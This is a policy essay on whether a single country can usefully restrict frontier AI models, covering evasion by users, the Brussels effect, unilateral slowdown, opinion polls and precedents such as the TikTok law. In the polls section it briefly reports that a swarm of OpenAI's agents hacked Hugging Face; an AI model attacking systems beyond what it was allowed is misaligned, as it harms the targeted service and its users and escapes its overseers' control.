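Suppose instead that the danger comes from 100 people who want to use a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They have a strong motive to evade the restriction, and a VPN rule won't deter somebody planning mass murder. If 90 of them evade the restriction, it removes only 10% of the danger. If the other 10 find an equally dangerous substitute, it removes none.

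| Share of harm removed | Harmless substitute | Half as harmful | Equally harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grows with use, and 22% of users evade | 78% | 39% | 0% |
| 100 determined misusers, of whom 90 evade | 10% | 5% | 0% |

Both rows can describe the same rule, because one hundred misusers among ten million users are so few that measured leakage would be about 22% whether all of them evaded the rule or none did. A government could truthfully announce that 78% of users had given up the product while nearly all the misusers still had it.

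Small obstacles put off casual users, as with vaping in Australia, and leave the determined ones. Before the restriction, one user in 100,000 was a misuser. Afterwards, 90 of the roughly 2.2 million evaders are misusers, or about one in 25,000. The average evader is therefore about four times as likely to be a misuser as the average user was before.

The figure of 90 is invented, and there is little direct evidence about how would-be attackers respond to obstacles. Some would probably give up, because many criminals are impulsive or bad with computers. A person who is half-seriously asking about poisons may stop when the website requires a passport. A well-funded group would hardly notice the inconvenience.

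Even a 10% reduction in misusers can justify a rule if the disaster is bad enough. If each of the 100 misusers has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing $600 billion of damage, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If ten of them drop out, it falls to 8.6%, a reduction worth about $5.5 billion a year. In the example with the free substitute, the rule costs users about $750 million a year in evasion costs and poorer service. Enforcement and lost sales would add to this, but the rule could still easily be worthwhile, even though nine in ten misusers evade it. If each misuser's chance of success is one in 10,000, the benefit falls to about $600 million and the rule costs more than it saves. The decision therefore depends as much on how dangerous the misusers are as on how many evade the rule.

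A total ban also makes misusers harder to find, because many ordinary people use the gray market too. If ordinary people could use a monitored legal service, as Gomes proposes, perhaps only 2% of them would bother with the gray market. The 90 misusers would then be among about 200,000 people, or one in 2,200, and investigators would have far fewer harmless accounts to look through. This only works if the legal service is good enough that people want it, and Australia's pharmacy vapes are not.

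### Limiting harm to workers and institutions

A government might also worry that employers will replace staff faster than they can find other jobs, or that AI-written documents will overwhelm courts and schools. Organisations cause much of this harm and find it harder than individuals to evade a rule. A bank that replaced 500 call-centre workers with a forbidden model would have contracts and invoices for it, and the former workers would have a reason to report it. Leakage among large employers might be low even if half their staff used the same model at home.

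Most existing rules outside the United States and China already concentrate on such organisations. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places, including the EU, that have no frontier developer but still influence how people use AI. They found that the duties fall mostly on companies that deploy or buy AI, online platforms, and firms that a regulator already supervises for other reasons.

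Institutions can also often tolerate some evasion. If one pupil in 20 uses a chatbot to cheat on an essay, a teacher can still learn a fair amount about the class from the marks, but very little if half of them do. A court with staff to read 100 filings a day can cope with 110 but not with 1,000. In these cases a rule that stops most of the use may prevent nearly all of the harm.

Trade weakens the rule more than evasion does. A bank could close its call centre and hire a foreign contractor that uses the forbidden model legally. If 60 of every 100 threatened jobs can move abroad this way, the rule can save at most 40, even if every domestic company obeys. A survey of AI use inside the country would not detect this leakage. Nursing and plumbing jobs are harder to move abroad than programming and translation jobs.

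### Slowing the development of dangerous systems

Evasion by consumers matters least when the aim is to slow development. Subscriptions bought through a VPN or a relay still bring developers some money, but the pace of development depends mainly on who is allowed to train new models and how far behind their competitors are.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes two ways a developer can slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", using its advantage over competitors to spend more time on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and let others pass it. Both ideas apply to countries too. If the leading country is eight months ahead and stops, the world's most advanced model doesn't improve for about eight months. If the country in second place stops, the leader carries on as before.

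The United States may not have much of a lead over China to give up. According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Earlier estimates of the lag for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, mostly ranged from three to seven months. Half a year of extra safety work could be valuable, particularly if AI does much of the research, but that is roughly the most the United States could gain by stopping alone.

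### Risks that cross borders

Bad medical advice harms the person who follows it, but a disease engineered with a model's help can spread to other countries. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so if misusers are spread evenly across the world's population, a rule that stopped every misuser in Britain would reduce the danger to British residents from such a disease by about 1%. Hackers can also attack a British hospital from another country.

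The developer's location also matters. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. The developer's choices about training data and safeguards determine whether a model can make these images, but people can then make them wherever the model is available. Governments outside the US and China mostly respond by punishing the people who make them. In the rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions on what someone does with an AI system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions has a binding rule that makes developers evaluate their models.

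Punishing a local criminal is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model safer in other countries. To reduce the danger from abroad, a country has to change the models that people use there. The US government can sometimes do this through an order to an American company, as it did with Fable 5. Other governments have to rely on the value of their markets.

### Whether a large market can change what developers build

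The Brussels effect relies on this kind of market power. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who describes the effect as "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets".

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, trace the effect to two decisions. A company first decides whether to stay in the regulated market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell one version worldwide or keep a separate, unrestricted version for everyone else. Foreign users get the safer product only if the company stays and sells one version.

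The share of revenue that a market needs to supply depends on what the rule costs the company elsewhere. Take a rule about how a company trains its model, and assume that training a second version would be too expensive. The company can leave the market and lose its share of revenue there, *s*. It can instead comply everywhere, pay a compliance cost *c*, and lose a fraction *q* of its sales in other countries to competitors that don't have to comply. Complying is better for the company if

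*s* > (*q* + *c*) / (1 + *q*).

The table assumes that compliance costs 2% of worldwide revenue and that all revenue is equally profitable.

| Sales lost in other countries | Share of revenue the regulated market must supply |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 35% |

Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at about 20% based on spending on AI, 22% based on its share of the software market, and 15% based on its share of the world economy. At those levels the EU could impose a rule that cost developers 10% of their sales elsewhere, but one that cost them 25% would be borderline at best. The figures are several years old, and a particular company may earn a quite different share of its revenue in the EU.

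Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item about the company's stock-market filing. Even if every other country adopted the same rule, their combined share of revenue would fall just short of the 35% needed to impose a rule that cost Anthropic half of its American sales. Europe's share must be smaller.

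A country's number of users can make its bargaining position look stronger than it is. Almost 90% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. But advertisers pay much less to reach them. The image-sharing site Pinterest, for example, earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. If ChatGPT's advertising followed that pattern, these users would bring in only about a fifth of its advertising revenue.

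A country needs the most market power to make developers follow its strictest safety rules worldwide. Customers in other countries will hardly notice if a developer has to write a risk assessment or report serious incidents. But if the developer has to withhold its best model, many of them will move to a competitor, so it would probably rather leave a small market than accept the rule worldwide.

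The company could also easily sell different versions. A provider of a hosted model can block one country's users and keep serving everyone else. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung expect outright prohibitions to have little effect on products sold abroad. They think an effect is more likely if complying means changing a model early in its development, because the company would then have to maintain two versions from that point on.

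Researchers disagree about which of these descriptions fits the EU's AI Act, and Schwab and colleagues review both views. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more documents. Frontier models might be an exception if the rules eventually require changes to the models themselves. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already apply to the model itself, so the companies that signed it would find it expensive to customise their models for each market. Both could be right about different rules, since users abroad benefit from a safer model but not from documents given to European customers.

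So far the evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is modest. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13% have a formal framework for governing AI, and about half of those cite the Act in their public statements. Of the companies that cite it, 47% are based outside the EU. This means roughly 96 companies outside the EU, or 3% of the sample, cite the Act, and a company can cite a law without changing any product because of it.

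A better sign is that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU code. The Foundation attributes this to their wish to keep access to the European market. Privacy law also offers a precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American visitors the rights to delete and transfer their data, as EU law requires for Europeans. But a website loses few customers by adding those options, while a developer could lose many by weakening or withholding a model.

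There is also evidence against the Brussels Effect. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes American firms that responded to earlier EU rules by changing only their European services or making separate versions for Europe. Few governments have copied the AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, names Peru as the one country that stands out, with only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks.

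### The case against acting alone

Some people think that unilateral limits only hurt the country that sets them. Leicht (2026), whose work Schwab and colleagues also discuss, thinks it is counterproductive for countries without frontier developers to use domestic rules to constrain development elsewhere. These countries already suffer the disruption AI causes and get little of the profit. He thinks they should focus on how people and companies use AI at home, which is also where the trade-offs are most favourable for ordinary users and institutions.

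In the United States the argument is usually about China. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China through faster innovation and opposes "European style regulations" on developers. Writers at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, expect Beijing to agree to limits and then cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply, so a mutual slowdown would in practice be unilateral. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* applies the same worry to both sides, arguing that Washington would not accept a freeze without proof that Beijing was honouring it, and that Beijing would not pause while American firms were ahead.

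Many people in the industry also say that competition stops any single company or country from slowing down by itself. The AI Daily Brief reports that over 1,100 people signed a statement to this effect, called "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Companies have a financial interest in this view, but that doesn't make it false, and the signatories also complained that the world lacks the tools to slow down deliberately.

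### The case for acting alone

Others reply that China is not racing without restraint. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that developers had filed more than 700 generative AI models with the Chinese authorities by the end of 2025. Beijing also discouraged its AI companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than the Chinese ones available, to build up domestic chipmakers. The chip decision is stronger evidence that Beijing will accept slower progress for other goals. China's filing system covers political content as well as safety, so it is hard to tell how readily the government would block a profitable model because it was dangerous.

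Graylin and Rosenwasser support testing models at home, but think that restricting exports of American models drives foreign customers to Chinese open-weight models. These Chinese models made up less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models there in 2026. Low prices must explain much of this growth, which was under way long before the order against Fable 5.

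A country's example could also change what its rivals do. Carlsmith illustrates this with invented numbers for a race between two countries to build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, perhaps because it is more careless, and 10% if neither rushes. A country therefore has a reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush, but is much safer waiting if it expects its rival to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

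On the same numbers, slowing down first would make sense if the rival were likely enough to follow. If your country stops and the rival follows with probability *p*, the risk is 10*p* + 60(1 − *p*) percent, which is below 50% if *p* is above one in five. If a joint slowdown only reduced the risk to 30%, *p* would have to be above one in three. A government that cares a great deal about which country wins would want *p* to be higher still. Carlsmith thinks restraint within one country has limited effect because some other country will be less restrained. He is more hopeful about rules that stop companies within the same country from racing each other.

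The United States might have more influence over its rivals than it appears to. *America First*, an openly speculative essay, raises the possibility that foreign developers depend on the public capabilities of American models, for example by distilling those models. If so, slower American releases could also slow foreign competitors, without any treaty. The essay suggests measuring how much of each foreign release comes from American work, which would help settle the question.

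Some unilateral measures impose too little burden for these objections to matter much. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to act later. For example, a government could hire people who know how to test models and pass a law that lets it respond quickly in an emergency. Few would leave because of these measures, and customers would have almost nothing to evade. The measures wouldn't remove much danger until the government used its powers, but the government would be better prepared if a rival agreed to slow down or a serious accident changed public opinion.

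## What people want as users and what they want as voters

Each year more Americans use AI, and more want the government to restrain it. In the argument against acting alone, people appear mostly as customers who want frontier AI enough to put up with extra trouble to get it (premise 1) and who, if they go without, will press the government to drop the rule (premise 5). But customers also vote, and someone who would use a VPN to keep a chatbot might still vote for the rule that blocked access to it.

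### How many people use AI and how much they would miss it

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in the summer of 2024, and roughly one in four use them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew changed its question in between, so the new wording may explain some of the growth. But the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, shows a similar trend. Between April and November 2025, the share of adults using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it that way fell from 51% to 38%.

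These figures don't show how much people would miss AI. Sales don't either, because most users pay nothing. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure this directly. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up every AI tool for a month for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve.

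On average, users would have needed $124.50 to give up AI for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. But half of them would have done it for about $11. The average is much higher than the median because a minority value these tools a great deal, and 12% turned down even $500. Regular users and people who use AI at work wanted more than others. The paper reports the 2025 median as both $3.39 and $2.27.

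The average multiplied by 115 million users is $172 billion a year, far more than users pay. *What is generative AI worth?* (Nguyen, 2026), an update by one of the same researchers, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, because the value per user fell slightly.

These results allow a rough test of premise 1. A curve of the type the researchers used, drawn through their median and average, implies that about half of users would keep their AI tools if that meant an extra $12 a month in money and trouble, and a little over a third would at $40. In the earlier invented example, raising the burden from $12 to $40 cut the share of evaders from 55% to 14%. Real demand for AI seems much harder to discourage, at least when a restriction takes away every AI tool at once. The same curve implies that fewer than a third of users get about nine-tenths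 of the total value.

The survey may overstate demand, because nobody had to give anything up and people usually ask for more to part with something than they would pay to get it. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and may rely on AI more than most people do. But a month is short, and some people who could easily manage without AI for that long might want much more than twelve times the money to give it up for a year.

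### The newest model or any good one

Most restrictions now under discussion would remove only the newest or most dangerous models. A user would then lose the difference between the restricted model and the next best one, and the survey didn't cover that loss.

Indirect evidence suggests that the difference is small for most people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. People who used several tools didn't value AI significantly more than similar people who used one, perhaps because the tools are close substitutes for the average user. Participants used 2.6 products on average, so many of those who lost one would already have another. The value per user also fell slightly between March and July 2026, although companies released better models in those months, including Fable 5. The fall was small enough to be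 noise, but the value would probably have risen if people cared a lot about having the latest model.

Programmers seem to be an exception. People who used AI for technical help valued it more than others did, and many Chinese developers pay unauthorised resellers for Claude even though good Chinese models are cheap and legal. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for AI in general, but for the newest model alone only among a minority with demanding work.

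### What the polls show

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC. The result was close to Pew's February result.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 25% | 8% |

The Pew row comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew let people answer "not sure", which probably explains its lower figures in the other two columns. The share who said "too fast" was almost the same in both polls, although in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

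In the same week of September, Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results:

- 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.
- 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

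*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five good surveys with different questions about AI, because wording matters in such polls. In every survey, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, though the size of the gap varied. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

People who criticize AI often use it too. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year before. Over the same year, the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, according to trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

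In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), even heavy users of AI leaned negative on one question, with 34% giving a negative view and 23% a positive one. Non-users were more negative, at 46% to 11%. Heavy use seems to go with liking AI more, though people who liked it from the start may simply use it more.

Gallup surveyed 37 countries and found more optimism than concern about AI overall, but high levels of worry in the West (Diego-Rosell 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). People in rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). A restriction might therefore be popular in the countries where it would inconvenience the most people.

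### How a person can use a product and want it limited

Suppose Maria gets $11 of value a month from a chatbot, and 100 million other people use it too. She believes that AI gives her a 1% chance each year of dying in a disaster, and that the chance would fall to 0.5% if everybody stopped using it.

If only Maria stops using the chatbot, she loses $132 of value a year and reduces her risk by about one in 20 billion. If a law makes everybody stop, she loses the same $132 but reduces her risk by one in 200. American regulators typically value preventing one death at over $10 million, which makes a one in 200 reduction worth more than $50,000. So she can sensibly keep using the chatbot and vote for the law.

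Economists call this a collective action problem. Maria's use of the chatbot shows only that it is worth more to her than the tiny risk her own use adds. She could still support restrictions that applied to everyone without being a hypocrite.

The same reasoning weakens the law once it has passed. If Maria evades it, she adds no more to the risk than her ordinary use did before, so she could vote for the ban and then buy a VPN to get around it. Some people will obey because they think it's right or because others do, like the Australian teenagers who said they would stay off social media if about two-thirds of their peers did. But a popular vote for a rule doesn't guarantee low leakage.

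Like Maria, a country acting alone gives up the product and removes only part of the danger. A voter might therefore favour a worldwide limit and oppose a national one. Most polls don't cover this distinction. In the Quinnipiac survey, 69% also said it was important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that nobody knows how these respondents rank that against safety.

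### Whether the worries are strong enough to matter

Telling a pollster that AI should slow down requires no sacrifice. None of these questions asked people whether they would give up a model they use, and most respondents probably think of "slowing development" as something that affects AI companies rather than themselves.

The best evidence that the worries are weakly held is a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. People who fully expected extinction would be unlikely to care more about issues such as petrol prices, so some of the 27% may have been expressing general dislike of the technology.

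Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, AI still ranked well behind the cost of living as a voter concern, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped Gallup's list.

Views of this kind can still harden quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but the polls gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Opposition to data centres, an issue closer to AI, has also grown. In September, 72% told Quinnipiac they would oppose a new one in their community, up from 65% in March, and many candidates from both parties campaigned against AI expansion.

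If few people vote on their fear of AI, a government gains little by restricting it. But few people have so far voted on their wish to keep AI either, because nobody has taken it away from them for long. Premise 5 needs evidence of what happens when a government threatens to take a product away from many voters, and the United States provides a very good example.

### The US law against TikTok

In April 2024, Congress passed a law giving TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business, which had about 170 million users. If it didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched.

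| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | TikTok prompts its users to call Congress, and the House passes an early version of the bill by 352 votes to 65 |
| April 2024 | Congress passes the final law, and President Biden signs it |
| 17 January 2025 | The Supreme Court upholds the law unanimously |
| 18–19 January 2025 | TikTok goes offline for about 14 hours |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump, on his first day back in office, orders 75 days of non-enforcement |
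| April–September 2025 | Trump extends the delay four times |
| January 2026 | A joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners takes over TikTok's US operations |

In the days before the TikTok deadline, several hundred thousand Americans joined RedNote, another social app, partly to mock the government. RedNote's owner is also in China, so the law had briefly moved these people to an app with the same hazard or a worse one. Most of them lost interest once TikTok came back.

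The Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to Trump, but TikTok shut down anyway and told users that Trump had promised to work on a solution. It returned the next day, after he said he would delay the ban. The law allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way, but Trump's extensions lasted a year in all, and Congress did not stop him.

In the TikTok joint venture, Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX hold 15% each. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%, and also keeps TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses. The venture stores Americans' data and is retraining the recommendation system, which it licenses from ByteDance. Critics doubt that the arrangement gives the United States the clean break Congress wanted. But the law did change who controls the app, which would not have happened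 if the ban had collapsed.

### Who saved TikTok

The users' campaign failed. In March 2024, TikTok prompted its users to call their representatives, and the calls flooded congressional offices. Some members said the campaign had convinced them the app was dangerous, and a committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day.

Public support for a TikTok ban fell. Pew found that 50% of American adults supported one in March 2023, 38% that autumn, 32% in the summer of 2024 and 34% in early 2025, after the shutdown. Nearly all of the fall came before anyone had lost the app, so frustrated demand can't have caused it, though the prospect of a ban may have made some users think harder about the idea. Congress passed the law during this decline and has never repealed it.

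Trump made the decision that mattered. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but came out against a ban in March 2024 and later credited the app with helping him among young voters. He changed his mind ten months before the shutdown, so the shutdown can't have been the cause. Users mattered mainly as an audience he wanted to reach.

Investors also had a lot at stake. Jeff Yass, a large Republican donor whose trading firm owned a big share of ByteDance, met Trump shortly before the reversal, though Trump said they hadn't discussed TikTok. Oracle, which already hosted TikTok's American data, faced enormous fines if it kept doing so illegally, and later became an owner. TikTok fought the law in court, shut down a day early in a way that drew attention to Trump, and negotiated the sale.

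The 170 million users were probably necessary, since no politician would have saved an app that nobody used. But they didn't have to organise or vote on the issue. That is a weaker version of premise 5, in which a president expects to gain by sparing a popular product and has the power to do so. There is even less evidence that users caused other reversals. The Nigerian central bank named other reasons for letting banks serve cryptocurrency exchanges again, and the order against Fable 5 ended in a settlement with Anthropic.

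A president could treat an AI restriction the same way if the law relied on the executive to enforce it. The risk would be greatest for a rule that took a popular chatbot away from everyone on a fixed date.

### Uber in New York

Uber faced almost the same proposal twice in New York City. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of Uber and similar car services while the city studied their effect on traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed riders 25-minute waits or no cars at all, and asked them to email the mayor and the city council. Celebrities joined the campaign. In July the city dropped the cap and settled for a study.

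Three years later the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new licences for such cars for a year. Uber, which had many more riders by then, campaigned against the measure again.

Opposition to Uber had also grown. The number of cars for hire had risen from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, traffic had slowed, and taxi drivers' incomes had collapsed. Several drivers had killed themselves, and their colleagues and families told the council about the deaths. The public also trusted Uber less after a series of scandals. Consumer demand therefore did not prevent a limit once another group wanted one badly enough.

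The cap was also easy for riders to accept because it left every existing car on the road. In 2015 Uber had persuaded people that they were about to lose something, but that was much harder in 2018, when cars were plentiful. An AI rule that froze the release of more capable models would resemble the New York cap, since people would keep the models they already had. Jobs may give the group a grievance. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people wanted the government to make protecting American workers a priority. Yet Jain reports that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, the exceptions being software engineering and manufacturing, two of the most exposed.

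### AI features that Europeans had to wait for

European consumers have already had to wait for some AI products. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from iPhones in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. The act is a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their products to rivals. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch.

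In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its new image-capable Llama models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The models were open-weight, and the licence for the version Meta published that September barred people and companies based in the EU from using the image features. The files were easy to copy, so the licence mainly restrained companies careful about legal risk.

Some European users complained online, but nothing like Uber's rider campaign followed. Apple's customers still had a working phone and could install ChatGPT on it, so they lost a convenience rather than access to AI. The loudest complaint on their behalf came from Apple, which in 2025 called for the EU to repeal the Digital Markets Act and cited features that European customers were missing. By then, Apple Intelligence had launched in the EU without any change to the law.

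The EU has since weakened its AI Act, but consumers had little to do with it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit. The start date would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament and the member states then agreed to a delay.

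The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards needed for compliance weren't ready. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, had also asked for a two-year pause, and American companies and the US government wanted looser rules too. Over 100 civil society organisations opposed the Commission's plans.

Ordinary users had no reason to campaign for the delay, because the postponed duties would not have taken any chatbot away from them. The rules fell mainly on companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions. These companies knew what compliance would cost them and could pay lobbyists in Brussels, while few of the job applicants who might have benefited from the rules would have heard of them.

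## Where a restriction can be applied and how to tell if it holds

A state that can't close every way around a restriction at an acceptable cost (premise 3) can still choose which ones to close. The cost depends largely on who has to do the work. The state could check or punish users, or give orders to internet companies, app stores, banks, AI providers or data centres.

### Six places to apply a rule

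| Where | Who must cooperate | Main costs | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Police, courts, companies that check identity | Policing, stored identity records | Nervous and casual users | People who expect not to be caught, borrowed identities |
| Network | Internet providers | Filtering equipment, inspection of everybody's traffic | Direct visits | VPNs and relays not yet on the blocklist |
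| App store or device | Apple, Google, Microsoft | Little money, but devices report facts about their owners | The official app | Websites, software from elsewhere |
| Payment | Banks, card companies | Little, since banks already hold the records | Paid subscriptions | Free accounts, cryptocurrency, resellers |
| Provider | The AI company | Lost sales, identity checks | Nearly all direct use of a hosted model | Relays, open-weight models |
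| Data centre | Cloud companies, owners of large machines | Record-keeping, less business secrecy | Local hosting of full-size open-weight models | Small models at home, data centres abroad |

A rule that limits who may use a model needs a way to check who qualifies. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) compares three methods: uploading an identity document, estimating age from a face, and showing a digital credential, which is a signed file that can prove one fact about its owner without revealing the rest. On the pornography sites that Ofcom studied, face estimation made up 68% of completed checks and digital identity services made up 2%. But a face scan can't show someone's nationality or whether they are a licensed biologist. An AI rule based on nationality or approval would need documents or credentials, and Ofcom found that people are less comfortable proving their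 age than having it estimated.

Age checks are fairly cheap. Most companies that gave Ofcom a set-up cost put it in the tens of thousands of pounds, though some large ones spend tens of millions or more a year worldwide on their own systems. The loss of privacy is harder to measure because, as Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) points out, people who want the service may have no real alternative to trusting the checking company.

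Blocking at the network tends to spread to other technologies. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that a state which checks ages will be tempted to ban VPNs, then the Tor network, and then operating systems that people install themselves, because each can be used to get around the checks. A proposed California law would cover every operating system, including free ones such as Linux.

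App stores and devices are attractive places to apply a restriction because few companies have to cooperate. According to EPPC (2025), a conservative American think tank that supports age checks, Apple and Google account for 99% of the mobile market, and Apple and Microsoft for 89% of desktop computers. American courts have blocked some state laws on app stores, as Lawfare reports, but the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites. Ofcom will report on British app stores by January 2027. Removing a chatbot from the stores does little by itself, since people can still open it in a browser.

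Payment controls suit gambling sites much better than AI chatbots. The Dutch gambling regulator, the KSA, plans to disrupt the commercial and technical companies that keep unlicensed sites running, according to the gaming news site CPG. A gambling site can't make money without taking bets, but only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. A payment rule for AI would mainly affect the programmers and companies that buy the best models, and some resellers already accept cryptocurrency.

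A government can restrict the largest open-weight models through the data centres that run them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies verify who their customers are, keep records, and classify workloads, for example by working out whether a customer is training a model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) raises the possibility of including large companies that use their own machines. Both proposals mainly target developers of frontier AI, not people who want a chatbot. Somebody who rents a few machines to run a finished model would probably be harder to identify than somebody who uses thousands for months to train one. Even if a government stopped domestic companies from hosting a model, its people could rent access to it from a company abroad.

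### Willing and unwilling providers

One order to the provider of a hosted model can replace millions of checks on users, as the order against Claude Fable 5 did, but only if the provider obeys.

OpenAI itself withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023, according to Xataka On's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek*. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to AP (2025).

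On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, forbade the companies behind DeepSeek to process Italian users' data until they had fixed the problems it found (Bird & Bird, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*). The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, but the head of the authority told ANSA he didn't know whether his office was the reason (*DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores*, 2025). When the order came out, Xataka On could not tell how Italy would enforce it.

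OpenAI had paying customers in Europe that it wanted to keep, while DeepSeek was giving its app away. A regulator has little leverage over a foreign company with no revenue or staff in the country, so it has to restrict access through internet providers and app stores, which gives users more ways to get around the restriction.

DeepSeek could not have recalled its open-weight models even if it had been willing to comply with a restriction. A rule on the developer of such models has to come before release, from a government with authority over the developer. Most countries lack that authority, so they cannot apply the strongest form of control to the models that are hardest to control after release.

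### Which designs people bother to evade

Where a rule applies affects how hard it is to evade, while its design affects how much people lose by obeying it. The table compares five designs using the earlier example, in which the product is worth an average of $20 a month more to its users than they pay, and evasion costs $12 a month. It assumes that $4 of the $12 is the effort of setting up evasion ($96 in total, spread over two years), and that the previous model provides 80% of the newest one's extra value.

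| Design | Extra value lost by obeying | Monthly cost of evasion | Share who evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country bans the product | 100% | $12 | 55% |
| Several countries ban it together | 100% | $40 | 14% |
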